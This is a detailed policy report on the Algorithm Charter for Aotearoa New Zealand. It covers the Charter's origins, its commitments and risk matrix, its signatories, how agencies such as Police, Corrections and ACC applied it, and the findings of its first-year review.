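# The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand: the agencies that signed it and how they carried it out

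## What the Charter asks and which agencies signed it

The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand is a public commitment by government agencies to take care with algorithms that inform decisions about people. Stats NZ, the country's statistics agency, wrote it, and the Minister of Statistics launched it in July 2020. Joining is voluntary, and an agency joins when its chief executive signs. The Charter is not legally binding and has no sanctions or formal process for monitoring compliance, according to the terms of reference in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), which the consultancy Taylor Fry carried out.

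### How the Charter came to be voluntary

The work began in 2018, when two officials led an effort to find out which algorithms the government was using. They were the Government Chief Data Steward, who heads Stats NZ and leads on data across government, and the Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads on digital technology across government. According to data.govt.nz, the government's data website, fourteen agencies assessed their own algorithms. The officials summarised the answers in an Algorithm Assessment Report that October.

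The exercise concentrated on "operational" algorithms, which produce or materially inform decisions that significantly affect people. Agencies reported having few of these. Stats NZ's *Feedback from agencies on the Algorithm Charter* (2020), a note to the minister, put the number at between one and six per agency. Officials were more concerned that agencies' safeguards differed.

In 2019 officials considered a mandated action plan, a voluntary charter and a programme to improve data ethics among government analysts. Ministers endorsed the charter and the analyst programme in June 2019, as Stats NZ's *Responding to feedback on the Algorithm Charter* (2019) records, and agreed that the work might eventually lead to regulation of public and private algorithms. The public did not see a draft until October, so the consultation can't be why the Charter is voluntary. Officials modelled it on the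 Accessibility Charter, an earlier voluntary pledge to make government information usable by everyone. Agencies that signed the Accessibility Charter report on their progress every six months, but the Algorithm Charter has no reporting duty.

Stats NZ consulted 28 agencies on the early draft, and 17 replied in writing. Some were ready to sign. Others liked the purpose but worried about scope and accountability. Some said they wouldn't sign the draft as it stood, or saw no point in signing because they used no algorithms. Officials heard objections that a charter was too weak, and also that anything stronger would go too far.

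The October draft had ten points. Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches draft algorithm charter for government agencies* (2019) reported that most heads of departments and agencies were expected to sign. Stats NZ's *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) summarises the 34 submissions received by the end of 2019, 22 of them from organisations. Most supported having a charter, but a good number wanted a firmer one. Ten proposed a body to advise agencies and keep their practice consistent, with suggestions ranging up to a new regulator. Internet NZ, the non-profit that runs the .nz domain, wanted the government to require agencies with operational algorithms to accept the Charter. Te Mana Raraunga, a network that argues for Māori authority over Māori data, thought a charter "highly likely to fail" and called for regulation with mechanisms for accountability and redress.

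If anything, feedback from the consultation went against a purely voluntary text. Stats NZ replied that each chief executive already answers to the State Services Commissioner, and that people can already complain to the Ombudsman or the Privacy Commissioner. These safeguards exist, but they mainly help people who know that an algorithm played a part in their case, knowledge the Charter was supposed to provide.

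### The six commitments

Signing involves two promises. Every signatory promises to assess the impact of the decisions its algorithms inform. It then promises to apply six commitments, but only as far as the resulting risk rating calls for them. In the text of the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) the six are:

- **Transparency.** Explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions. This *may* include plain-English documentation, information about the data and processes (unless a lawful restriction prevents it), and published information about how the agency collects, secures and stores data.
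- **Partnership.** Deliver clear public benefit by building a perspective from te ao Māori, the Māori world view, into the way the agency develops and uses algorithms, in keeping with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the Crown.
- **People.** Identify and actively engage with those who have an interest in algorithms, and consult those affected by their use.
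- **Data.** Understand the limitations of the data, and identify and manage bias.
- **Privacy, ethics and human rights.** Regularly peer review algorithms for unintended consequences, and act on what the reviews turn up.
- **Human oversight.** Nominate a contact for public inquiries, provide a channel for challenging or appealing decisions, and explain clearly what role humans play in them.

The Charter uses the word "may" only in its transparency commitment, where it applies to the three things an outsider could most easily check. An agency can publish none of them and still comply with the Charter's wording, provided it explains its decisions in some other way. No commitment mentions a public list of algorithms. In February 2020, Stats NZ suggested that the Chief Data Steward could publish a quarterly list of new algorithms, but the final text doesn't include this idea.

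The signed version made other changes to the October draft. It dropped the requirements that agencies offer technical information on request and take account of named communities (LGBTQI+ people, Pasifika and people with disabilities). The draft only required agencies to explain what methods of appeal existed, but signatories now promise to provide a channel for appeals. Half of the submissions supported the te ao Māori commitment but asked for it to go further and be clearer about what agencies would do. The final wording ties the commitment to the Treaty and does not specify how agencies should meet it. The Charter does not cover Māori data sovereignty, meaning Māori rights over data about Māori, on the ground that it is complex and needs separate treatment.

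Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers some of the same ground as the Charter. The individual writer johnielb points out in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* that the directive specifies which levels of impact need peer review and which experts are qualified to do it. The Charter asks for peer review "regularly" but doesn't set an interval or say who should do it. The Charter does call for engagement with affected communities and for an indigenous perspective in all cases, while the Canadian directive requires engagement only when an impact assessment shows a need for it and doesn't require an indigenous perspective.

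### The risk matrix

The matrix combines the likelihood of an unintended harm during standard operations with its impact to give a risk rating. Likelihood can be *improbable* (unlikely but possible), *occasional* (likely some time) or *probable* (likely often), and impact can be *low*, *moderate* or *high*. At a low rating the agency *could* apply the Charter, at a moderate rating it *should*, and at a high rating it *must*. The accompanying text also mentions "critical" risk, which is not a rating in the matrix.

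In a hypothetical case, an agency that pays emergency rent grants uses a program to score every application for signs of fraud. The program holds the highest-scoring applications until a staff member reviews them, which can take two weeks. This delays honest applicants most weeks, so the likelihood of harm looks probable. The impact is harder to rate. The Charter defines low impact as isolated "and/or" not serious, and high impact as widespread "and/or" serious. Read literally, both definitions fit wrongful holds, which are isolated because they affect few people but serious because they can cause someone to lose their home.

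If the agency rates the likelihood of harm as probable and the impact as high, the program falls in the highest-risk corner of the grid and the agency must apply the Charter. But a manager could argue that real harm is improbable because staff nearly always clear a hold before the rent is due, and that the few remaining cases are isolated. That would move the program to the opposite corner, where applying the Charter is optional. After making this assessment, the agency would have no further obligations under the Charter and wouldn't have to show anyone its reasoning.

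Stats NZ anticipated some of these problems. In *Releasing the Algorithm Charter* (2020), a briefing from 9 July, officials told the minister that a small number of agencies wanted detailed definitions of each category, and that civil society might object to agencies rating themselves. They answered that agencies know their own work best and have the public's interests in mind. They also promised a support document with worked examples and a review after one year. Their answer addresses bad faith but not honest disagreement over ratings, and some agencies later told the Year 1 Review that they thought another agency had rated a key algorithm too low.

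The matrix also explains why the Charter doesn't define "algorithm". The stated reason is that harm has little to do with technique, since a very simple rule can do as much damage as a neural network if it is used to decide something important. That argument is fair, but it came after the drafts of early 2020, which defined an algorithm roughly as an analytical process that interprets information to find patterns and so inform decisions. The problem with a definition was which processes it would bring under the Charter.

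Many public submitters wanted the Charter to cover every algorithm. In February 2020 Stats NZ proposed to cover all new algorithms from the date of signing and all existing ones after five years. Within two weeks some agencies, including heavy users of data, had said they wouldn't sign on that basis. They expected high compliance costs, especially if the Charter covered "business rules", the simple fixed rules that agencies apply by the hundred. Officials drew up four options for ministers, including one limited to operational algorithms and one that would start with those and widen after two years. The matrix replaced all of these. Under the matrix, the Charter could cover every algorithm in principle, while each agency decided how much it would cover in practice. Most of the agencies Stats NZ was working with supported this approach.

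### Who signed, and when

The Chief Data Steward sent out formal invitations on 9 July 2020, and the launch followed about three weeks later. The minister, James Shaw, in *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*, named 21 signatories:

- the ministries of Education, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Māori Development, Social Development and Transport
- the ministries for the Environment, Pacific Peoples and Women, and Oranga Tamariki, the ministry for children
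- the departments of Corrections and Internal Affairs, Inland Revenue, Land Information New Zealand and Stats NZ itself
- the New Zealand Transport Agency, the Defence Force and the Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs the national injury insurance scheme
- the Social Wellbeing Agency, the Pike River Recovery Agency and Te Arawhiti, the office for relations between Māori and the Crown

In a post that week in *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, Craig Jones wrote that "more than 20" agencies had signed, a looser version of the minister's 21. Jones was the deputy chief executive at Stats NZ responsible for the Charter.

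The number soon went out of date. Open Government Partnership New Zealand's *Commitment 8 progress report* (2020) for July to September gave 26, as did the December edition. The Year 1 Review, dated 20 December 2021, gives 27, although a background passage in it still gives 26. The list on data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* had 29 names in June 2026.

The 2026 list omits one agency named in the minister's release, the Pike River Recovery Agency, and adds nine others. If no other agency joined and left in between, five of the nine joined by the end of September 2020, one during 2021 and three after that.

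It is harder to tell which agencies signed on those dates, because the list of signatories is undated. The clearest case is the police, whose release of 30 September, *Police strengthen commitments to use technology safely and responsibly* (2020), says they signed the week before. The Education Review Office, which evaluates schools, had joined by 3 April 2024, when a member of the public who had seen it on the list wrote to it. The letter is in the office's *Official Information Act request for Algorithm Charter of Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024). The Public Service Commission, which oversees the public service, also answered questions about the Charter that year, in *Information request regarding Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024).

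The two lists show only that the other agencies signed after the launch and no later than June 2026. These agencies include the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), the Ministry of Health, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the Tertiary Education Commission, which funds universities and polytechnics, and the Institute for Public Health and Forensic Science (PHF Science). MBIE promises on its website to apply the Charter where algorithms can significantly affect people's wellbeing. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade was one of the few government bodies to make a submission on the 2019 draft.

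The last of the nine, the Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission (Te Hiringa Mahara), monitors and advocates but provides no services to the public. It told a requester that it used no algorithms to inform or make decisions and didn't expect to in the foreseeable future (Te Hiringa Mahara, 2024). Being listed as a signatory therefore doesn't show that an agency uses algorithms the Charter would cover.

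### When a signatory changes or disappears

The list of signatories only partly reflects mergers, closures and name changes among government agencies. The page with the list gives its last review date as 15 June 2023. In June 2026 it still described Stats NZ as "now commencing work" on the findings of a review that had finished in December 2021.

The Pike River agency existed only to re-enter the coal mine where 29 men died in 2010, and it is no longer listed. Te Arawhiti and the Social Wellbeing Agency are still listed under the names they signed with. The Social Wellbeing Agency had been called the Social Investment Agency until shortly before it signed in 2020.

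A larger change came in 2026. LiveNews.co.nz's *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (2026), a repost of a government release from August, mentions a Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport among the agencies working with Stats NZ. The new ministry's name covers the fields of at least two signatories, the Ministry for the Environment and the Ministry of Transport. The June list includes those two as separate bodies and does not include the new ministry.

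The Charter has no clause on whether a successor agency inherits the commitment, or on expiry, renewal or withdrawal. The pledge begins "Our organisation", and three people sign for that organisation on a given date: the chief executive, the chief privacy officer and the senior manager responsible for algorithms. Because there is no legal duty to pass on, the natural reading is that a new ministry has promised nothing until its own chief executive signs. An agency that only changes its name would still be committed, because the organisation that signed still exists. The Year 1 reviewers seem to have taken a similar view of new bodies. They noted that some agencies hadn't been operating when the Charter was introduced and suggested contacting new ones every year, which would make little sense if membership passed to them automatically.

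This matters most for algorithms already in use. A new ministry can take over a scoring tool, with its data and staff, without taking on the closed organisation's promise to explain and peer review it.

### The agencies that did not sign

Several large agencies are missing from the June 2026 list: the Treasury, the Customs Service, the Ministry for Primary Industries, the Department of Conservation and Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals. Both intelligence agencies, the Security Intelligence Service and the Government Communications Security Bureau, are also missing.

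The intelligence agencies did not sign the Charter. Their heads explained to Stats NZ before the launch that the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security already oversaw their algorithms rigorously enough, according to a footnote in the February 2020 briefing. That may be true of oversight, but an inspector-general doesn't explain to the public how algorithms inform decisions, which is the purpose of the Charter's transparency commitment.

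Experts who spoke to the Year 1 reviewers pointed out that the matrix measures impact on New Zealanders, so it misses algorithms aimed at the natural environment, which the Department of Conservation might use. The department itself is not on record as giving this as a reason for not signing the Charter.

Other agencies, which the reviewers didn't name, explained why they hadn't signed. Most said they made no meaningful use of algorithms, so saw no need to sign. Some had agreed with Stats NZ in 2020 that they were low risk, and some meant to sign later. Some had never heard of the Charter, and the reviewers guessed that the people Stats NZ first dealt with had since moved on. These reasons aren't very troubling if the agencies were right about their own use of algorithms, but an agency that doesn't know about the Charter probably hasn't checked its tools against the matrix.

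One non-signatory, "known to be a sophisticated user of algorithms", had a different reason. It told the reviewers it feared that it couldn't find the resources to comply. They didn't name it, but their list of interviews narrows the possibilities. They had picked 14 agencies as the most likely to have high-risk algorithms. Ten of these had signed at the launch and the police had signed that September, which leaves three: the Ministry of Health, Customs, and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment.

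Customs is the most likely of the three to be the unnamed agency, since it appears neither among the launch signatories nor on the 2026 list. If the reviewers interviewed only one agency outside the Charter, it was almost certainly Customs. But their wording allows for more than one, and the unnamed agency was thinking of signing in the near future, which would also fit a ministry that later did. The identification is therefore an inference, though evidence that the other two signed before December 2021 would more or less settle it.

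Buddle Findlay's *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, a law firm's briefing, takes the review to show that a number of data-heavy agencies had not signed the Charter. The reviewers described only one, writing of "at least one significant example" of an agency that feared the cost of complying. They were unsure whether the fear was justified. They thought a sophisticated user of algorithms was better placed than most to judge what full compliance would take, but this agency seemed to have misread parts of the Charter and so may have overestimated the work. Few signatories had by then applied the commitments to specific algorithms, so there was little experience to check the estimate against.

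## Stocktakes, registers and internal rules that agencies published from 2020

The government already had a list of algorithms when the Charter came out. In an appendix to the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), the participating agencies describe their operational algorithms. The report came out of the exercise that led to the Charter. The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm assessment agency submissions June July 2018* (2018) contains the agencies' own submissions. Inland Revenue's is about six pages long, and the one from MBIE, which includes Immigration New Zealand, is about twelve.

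These descriptions date from mid-2018. Several signatories have since added newer lists of their algorithms and rules for controlling them, though some of those rules would probably have existed without the Charter.

### Justice

The clearest product of the Charter is the Ministry of Justice's web page *The Algorithm Charter*. In September 2025 it listed three operational algorithms, all in the unit that collects court fines, reparation and similar debts. None uses machine learning. The first uses a points system to rank incoming work for staff. The second looks for debtors' new contact details by matching records with the Ministry of Social Development, Inland Revenue and a credit reporting agency. The third identifies people whose wages or benefits the ministry could take money from.

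The ministry answers the same set of questions about each algorithm. The last entry describes Automatic Attachment Orders, a program the ministry has used since 2016 to automate a repetitive manual job. An attachment order instructs an employer, or the benefits service Work and Income, to pay part of a debtor's wages or benefit to the ministry. Every day the program applies set criteria to information about each case and the debtor's history, and lists the cases eligible for an order. Collections officers check the list and issue the orders, which the ministry reports they now do more efficiently. The entry ends with a rating on the Charter's risk matrix.

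Someone whose pay has shrunk can learn from this that a program selected their case, what kind of information it used and that a person was supposed to check it, which is roughly the purpose of the transparency commitment. But none of the ministry's questions covers errors, peer review or ways to challenge an order, so a reader can't tell how often officers remove a case from the list. The contact-matching entry raises a similar doubt, because new details can trigger an automatic letter, and a wrong match could tell a stranger about someone's fines before any officer has checked it.

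### Police

Police published a good deal more. In July 2020, an internal review by New Zealand Police (2020) judged their use of new technology "reasonably conservative" but recommended central governance and a standard process for adopting it. The resulting policy came out in September 2020, the month police signed the Charter, according to New Zealand Police's *Trial or adoption of new policing technology*. In the policy, New Zealand Police also describe it as a chance to align better with the Charter and an older set of data principles, so the Charter was an additional reason for work already under way.

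The Charter had more influence on the stocktake. Police commissioned it from Taylor Fry, which later reviewed the Charter's first year, and told RNZ (*Police using algorithms a huge problem for biases researcher says*) that they wanted to make sure they weren't breaching the Charter. They released the stocktake in July 2021. Taylor Fry found about two dozen algorithms in use or development and assessed the ten riskiest. One had screened young offenders for risk since 2009, and nobody had assessed its predictive accuracy since 2016. Since 2017, another had helped compile a daily list of the five highest-risk offenders, nationally and in each district. A third estimated whether someone who had committed family violence would reoffend within two years.

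Police were developing a tool for roadside stops that would predict a driver's chance of getting into serious trouble on the road over the next three years. Taylor Fry and the independent expert panel that advises police on technology both raised concerns about it, and New Zealand Police's *Technology list and panel advice show Police technology policies are working* (2021) announced that work on it had stopped. This is the best evidence in any signatory's published material that a review prompted by the Charter changed what an agency did, though the panel, which police set up separately, deserves some of the credit.

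The panel was less happy with the stocktake itself and questioned how the consultants had rated each algorithm. RNZ's *Police drop technology designed to predict motorists* (2021) gives the example of an algorithm that helps judge whether a common type of crime is solvable, which the consultants rated as low risk. The panel's chair, Colin Gavaghan, thought the risk might be higher if the result influenced whether an investigation began. The consultants' report mentioned Māori once and had almost nothing on tools for searching social media. The consultants were reassured that people, not algorithms, made the final decisions, but the panel warned that "nominal human oversight can offer false reassurance". The data expert Karaitiana Taiuru had a more basic objection, that the algorithms draw on records of biased policing. The police deputy chief executive, Mark Evans, replied that nothing in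 the advice suggested the algorithms had led to disproportionate outcomes, which is weak reassurance given how long the youth tool had gone without an accuracy check.

New Zealand Police then set out fuller rules in its *New Technology Framework* (2021). Whoever wants a new technology first decides whether the policy applies, and must tell a central team in writing if they decide it doesn't. Otherwise they write a proposal, and staff at arm's length from them rate it green, orange or red against every statement under ten principles. Where an algorithm is central to the technology, the proposer also fills in a questionnaire on its data, testing, bias and monitoring. If the algorithm is bought in, the supplier fills in the questionnaire too. A security and privacy group decides on the proposal, and a senior executive endorses or overrules the decision. The expert panel can advise at any point,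 and its job includes checking proposed algorithms against the Charter.

The police policy is stricter than the Charter's own risk matrix, because police must record any decision that the policy doesn't apply, and they assume it does apply when in doubt. However, the approval process covers only new technology and new uses of old technology, so a tool like the 2009 youth screening algorithm doesn't have to go through it unless police change what the tool does.

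In July 2026, after a request from a member of the public, New Zealand Police (2026) released a privacy analysis that shows one example of the rules in practice. It concerns a model that ranks people by their chance of assaulting an officer. The analysts assessed 2.5 million people in the police database against 2,100 measures, found that 46 of the measures were highly predictive and produced a list of around 3,000 names. Officers see an alert when they deal with someone on the list.

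When police wrote the analysis, they had no way to take a person off the list, no process for reviewing the algorithm and no oversight body for it. The analysis nevertheless recommended against a full privacy assessment, because its author expected the model's owners to refer the model to an oversight body. It also gives the model's accuracy as 90%, but a model that flagged nobody would score higher on the usual measure, because far fewer than one in ten of those 2.5 million people can have assaulted an officer. The document is undated, so police may have fixed these problems since.

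In November 2026 New Zealand Police still had the 2021 stocktake online, along with the panel's advice and the replies to it. They had since added material to the same page about technologies they were adopting, most recently the panel's advice on automated transcription and on a trial of number-plate recognition through officers' phones. The page had no newer algorithm stocktake, so the public account of their older algorithms was five years old.

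### Social Development

The Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, published a method instead of a list. It wrote the *Model Development Lifecycle* with the firm Nicholson Consulting and offers it to other agencies. On the method's web page, the ministry presents it as a way to meet its commitments under the Treaty, the Charter and the Data Protection and Use Policy, a government policy on respectful use of people's data.

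The Ministry of Social Development's *User Guide Model Development Lifecycle* (2021) defines a model as anything from artificial intelligence down to "simple business rules". Those are the rules that agencies had fought to keep out of the Charter a year and a half earlier. Before an algorithm goes live, it needs these approvals:

- The analytics manager signs for the model, its data and its fairness, and signs separately for privacy and ethics.
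- The IT manager signs for the way the algorithm runs in the ministry's systems.
- The communications manager signs for what the ministry will tell the public.
- The manager of the business unit most affected signs for the surrounding process and for consultation.
- A technical advisory group reviews the work.
- Two deputy chief executives, or the chief executive if the risks or benefits are high, authorise the launch.

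The lifecycle makes particular managers answerable for each algorithm, whereas signing the Charter commits an agency as a whole. The lifecycle's weak point is ethics, because the analytics manager who gives the approval is also responsible for the model. A privacy and ethics specialist works through the ministry's Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics framework with the developers and is supposed to ask them critical questions, but does not give the approval.

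The ministry names one example, an automated system that refers young people who are not in employment, education or training to Youth Service for support. The web page doesn't apply the Charter's six commitments to this example, but the guide shows where most of them would be relevant.

For *transparency*, the communications manager would approve an explanation telling young people, in terms they could follow, that a program referred them and what information it used. The business manager signs for consultation, which covers most of *partnership* and *people*. Māori would need a say in how the system works, and so would young people, including some it didn't refer.

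The *data* commitment, which covers bias, is harder. In the guide, bias concerns only the probabilities a model produces, while fairness concerns how the model and the process around it treat each group. Suppose the referral system estimated each school leaver's chance of long-term unemployment, and its estimates were right on average for Māori and for everyone else. The system would be unbiased in this sense, but it would refer more Māori school leavers if more of them were at high risk. Whether that was fair would depend on whether they experienced the referral as help or as surveillance.

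The guide sets a lower standard than the Charter's commitment on *privacy, ethics and human rights*, which includes regular peer review. The analytics manager decides whether a new algorithm needs an outside review, and a later overhaul is likely to need one only if new concerns have come up or circumstances have changed a lot.

Of the charter's commitments, *human oversight* fits the lifecycle worst. None of the thirteen headings in the lifecycle's guide for data scientists mentions oversight or appeals, though a team could deal with both under "model and process design". An appeal channel would let a young person object to an unwanted Youth Service referral, but someone the system passes over will probably never find out. To protect that person, the ministry would have to check the cases its system missed.

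According to the guide, most older algorithms will probably need significant work on transparency when the ministry next overhauls them, and thorough testing for fairness. The guide doesn't name these algorithms.

### Corrections

The Department of Corrections has used its main risk score, RoC*RoI, since 2001. The name stands for the risk of reconviction multiplied by the risk of reimprisonment, and the score is the probability that a person will be reconvicted and imprisoned within five years. Johnston, then the department's head of research, described it in unusual detail in *Assessing risk of re-offending* in February 2021. Scores below 0.3 counted as low risk and scores of 0.7 or more as high. The scores influence sentence planning, entry to rehabilitation programmes, community supervision and parole, but sentencing judges don't see them.

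The formula has about 35 variables, nearly all from a person's criminal record, and each has its own weight. Johnston names several, including sex, age at first conviction, the number and seriousness of offences and the time between them, but doesn't give the full set or the weights. In an information request titled *Updated information regarding ROC*ROI algorithm and Seriousness of Offence Scores*, Wilson wrote that Corrections had released details of the algorithm in 2012–2013 in answer to an earlier request, and asked whether they still held.

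The original weights came from people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993. Policing and sentencing have changed since then, and the score came to overstate the risk for people on community sentences, though it stayed accurate for released prisoners. Out of 100 people on community sentences with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, it predicted that 45 would be reconvicted and imprisoned, and about half that number were. The department's statisticians recalculated the weights from the records of about 40,000 people who left prison or began a community sentence in 2011. Outside reviewers checked the work, and one of them, Randolph Grace of Canterbury University, reported that the results could be replicated.

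Johnston argues that the old error did little harm, since at worst someone had to complete a rehabilitation programme they didn't need. That seems too generous, because the same article says better scores are expected to help match oversight and control to each person's risk. This suggests that inflated scores had also meant closer supervision for some people.

The dispute over the score's treatment of Māori began before the Charter. In 2005 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty, found that Corrections had not consulted Māori adequately when it developed the score, and called this "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles". It also found that nobody had established that the score caused prejudice to Māori. In *Corrections welcomes Waitangi Tribunal decision*, the department's chief executive was pleased that the Tribunal had "found no prejudice",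 which overstates the finding, because the Tribunal had found only that the evidence was insufficient.

Johnston defends the formula on the grounds that it leaves out ethnicity and predicts reoffending among Māori very well, though the article gives no separate figures for them. But an accurate score can still pass on bias. If police stop and charge Māori more readily for the same conduct, Māori build up longer records and get higher scores. The same policing then makes them more likely to be convicted again, as predicted. Johnston recognises the first part of this argument and notes that police have acknowledged bias in their front-line work, but treats the danger as mainly one for countries where judges use such scores in sentencing. New Zealand's Parole Board uses them as one consideration among several.

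It isn't clear whether the new weights strengthen or weaken the effect. Previous convictions count for more, which would strengthen it, but drug and driving offences, where police probably have a lot of discretion, count for less. Separate results for Māori from before and after the change would help, but they wouldn't settle the question, because the outcome the score predicts also depends on policing.

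None of this work came from the Charter. Johnston described the recalibration as independent of Stats NZ's review of algorithms, and wrote in February 2021 that Corrections was "currently preparing to sign", although the minister had named it as a signatory seven months earlier. The article goes through the Charter's principles one by one, mostly matching them with things the department already did. The department's newer promises were to keep recalibrating the score so that it stays accurate for Māori, and to give Māori academics a role in advising on its use and monitoring it.

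### ACC

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) had also explained its main algorithm before the Charter existed. In August 2018, a month before the system went live, ACC announced in *Claims approval process* the release of a technical summary, a privacy assessment and a report by the consultancy Deloitte. *Claims approval process* cited the data principles written by Stats NZ and the Privacy Commissioner.

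ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) explains how the system processes a claim. More than 250 small models first turn the free-text description of the accident into coded fields. Another model then estimates how likely ACC's staff would have been to accept the claim, based on factors such as the diagnosis, the person's age and the delay in lodging it. This model was trained on 12 million claims lodged between 2010 and 2016. A further model estimates how complex and costly the claim will be, and can switch a held claim to accepted if investigating it would cost more than the claim is worth. Claims that miss the threshold go to staff, and only staff can decline a claim.

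That last rule removes the most obvious harm, but a subtler one remains because the model predicts what ACC would have decided in the past. If staff were once more suspicious of certain kinds of claim, people who make them may still wait for a manual check while others get an answer at once. ACC rated this risk as low, expecting little extra delay and about as many declined claims as before.

ACC originally aimed to approve up to 80% of claims automatically, excluding sensitive and complicated ones. By the time it signed the Charter, it was automatically approving 92% of general cover claims, according to its statement *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*. The statement otherwise directed readers to pages about ACC's use of data. ACC's internal generative AI policy of August 2023, included in its *Documents relating to the Algorithm Charter of Aotearoa* (2024), lists the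 Charter among its foundations.

ACC's *Our privacy notice*, as it stood in May 2026, tells claimants that an algorithm approves around 90% of claims, that it can only approve, and that staff handle the rest. This short explanation is clear and easy to find. But the notice later says that with generative AI, as with algorithms, "a human is always involved before making a decision about you", which can't be literally true of the claims the algorithm approves.

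The promise that the algorithm can only approve claims also covers just the decision to accept a claim, not what happens later. Insurance Business' *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* reports that ACC uses AI to help pick out long-term claimants for further review. ACC's chief executive, Megan Main, responded that it considers each client's entitlements case by case. A review can still end someone's support, and the notice's section on algorithms describes only the approval of new claims.

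### Inland Revenue

Inland Revenue's public statement on the Charter, last updated in November 2025, is a few paragraphs long and describes a data governance programme that includes the six commitments and a risk assessment when the department uses algorithms. For AI, Inland Revenue follows guidance from the Government Chief Digital Officer and a July 2024 Cabinet paper that adopted the OECD's AI principles. The statement does not name any algorithms or give risk ratings. The department's 2018 submission is a better starting point for finding out which algorithms it uses.

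## The first-year review and the shared tools that followed, 2021 to 2023

By late 2021, agencies had published very different material under the Charter, and nobody had compared it. The Year 1 Review, which Taylor Fry completed that December, examined the agencies' progress. It is available on data.govt.nz.

### How the reviewers worked

Two consultants interviewed the 14 agencies they thought most likely to have high-risk algorithms, and ten outside experts, for about an hour each. The experts included academics, Māori data specialists and the anti-corruption group Transparency International New Zealand. The consultants also sent short online questionnaires to senior analytics managers, to 12 signatories that used few or no algorithms and to 18 agencies that hadn't signed.

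The terms of reference ruled out changes to the Charter's text or its voluntary nature. They also ruled out evaluating outcomes, which Stats NZ thought premature after a year, so the reviewers could report on agencies' progress but not on whether the people affected by algorithms were better off. The reviewers relied mostly on what agencies told them. They also read agencies' documents, but didn't test algorithms or audit compliance. Taylor Fry, which carried out the review, included its own stocktake for the police among the examples of good practice.

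### Wide support and early progress

Support for the Charter was almost universal. Agencies liked having a commitment that covered the whole of government, and some data teams had used it to get executives to listen to their concerns. One expert, however, found the commitments vague and accountability lacking.

Agencies had mainly responded with stocktakes and risk ratings. Some had also set up ethics committees, hired staff or asked suppliers harder questions about how their models worked. A few had chosen a simpler, less accurate model over a complex one because people could oversee the simpler one more easily.

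The reviewers couldn't always tell whether the Charter had caused these changes. They were surest about the lists of algorithms that some agencies had put online, most of which they thought wouldn't exist without the Charter. Stats NZ (2022) was less cautious in a briefing to the minister, which presented the new committees, roles and policies as results of the Charter.

Agencies had barely begun work on bias. Some lacked the expertise to measure it or to choose between kinds of fairness, and had no obvious place to go for help. Most had worked on the Charter on their own, and several worried that others had found a better approach.

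Agencies were also unsure what counted as an algorithm. Some had hundreds of processes to sort through and didn't know whether to count a single business rule or only a set of them. Others wondered whether to count algorithms that guide policy or funding, or tools that save staff time without informing a decision.

Agencies found the partnership commitment even harder to carry out. Most knew they should consult Māori but weren't sure what else to do. They kept asking the same few experts in te ao Māori and Māori data for help, often without paying them.

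The reviewers called public reporting "fragmented and incomplete". Some agencies were only starting a stocktake of their algorithms, and others had described a few selected ones. A few of the officials interviewed doubted that web pages would do much for public trust. That seems right, since people who don't know that an agency uses algorithms are unlikely to look for a list of them.

### Complaints about the risk matrix

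Most agencies found the matrix too simple to be of much use, especially those with the most sophisticated algorithms. Some ignored it and used their own tools.

Some agencies thought the matrix was too easy to "game" because agencies rate themselves. When agencies shared case studies, some concluded that another agency had underrated a key algorithm, which the reviewers took as a sign that agencies read the matrix differently. Some agencies also thought the matrix understated risk in general, because it counts direct effects on people but leaves out the effects of algorithms that shape social policy.

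The reviewers proposed a more detailed assessment that would require agencies to explain why they rated an algorithm low risk. Some agencies also wanted someone independent to take part in the rating.

### How heavy the burden was

Most signatories felt that the Charter imposed little burden, and none said it stifled innovation. By contrast, one non-signatory feared the cost of complying. It was almost certainly Customs, because the only other candidates, the Ministry of Health and MBIE, appear to have signed by the time of the review. Both are on the list of signatories that Stats NZ gave the minister in July 2022. That list has 28 names, one more than the reviewers counted, and includes the Public Service Commission, which they had surveyed as a non-signatory. Unless another agency left in between, the other 27 had all signed by the time of the review.

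The two views of the burden are largely compatible. Signatories were mostly describing the work of a stocktake and some risk ratings, while the non-signatory was estimating the burden of full compliance. The reviewers expected the next stage, applying the commitments to particular algorithms, to take the most work. The light burden signatories reported therefore mostly reflects how little they had done so far, and is weak evidence that the Charter is easy to comply with.

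### What the reviewers proposed

The reviewers scored their proposals from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease, with 5 the most important or the easiest. They acknowledged that the scores were subjective. These were the main proposals for new tools and bodies:

| Proposal | Importance | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| A Community of Practice where agencies share examples and problems | 5 | 4 |
| A detailed guide to good practice, including how to assess bias | 5 | 2 |
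| A public register of algorithms, updated every year | 4 | 2 |
| An oversight body for the Charter | 4 | 1 |
| Detailed guidance on the partnership commitment, written with Māori data experts | 4 | 2 |
| A more detailed risk assessment tool | 3 | 3 |
| Non-binding audits of compliance | 3 | 1 |

The oversight body would advise agencies and take complaints about misuse of the Charter's principles. Some of the experts suggested the audits, modelled on Archives New Zealand's five-yearly checks of agencies' public record keeping.

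### The government's response in 2022

The minister's briefing on the review is dated 27 July 2022, seven months after the reviewers finished, and the review was published around the same time. On 4 August, Scott, a member of the public, asked Stats NZ for any plan to act on it. Stats NZ refused that part of the request because no such plan existed or could be found (Scott, 2022, *Algorithm Charter Review response*). RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022) reported that there was no plan and that the government had hardly publicised the review.

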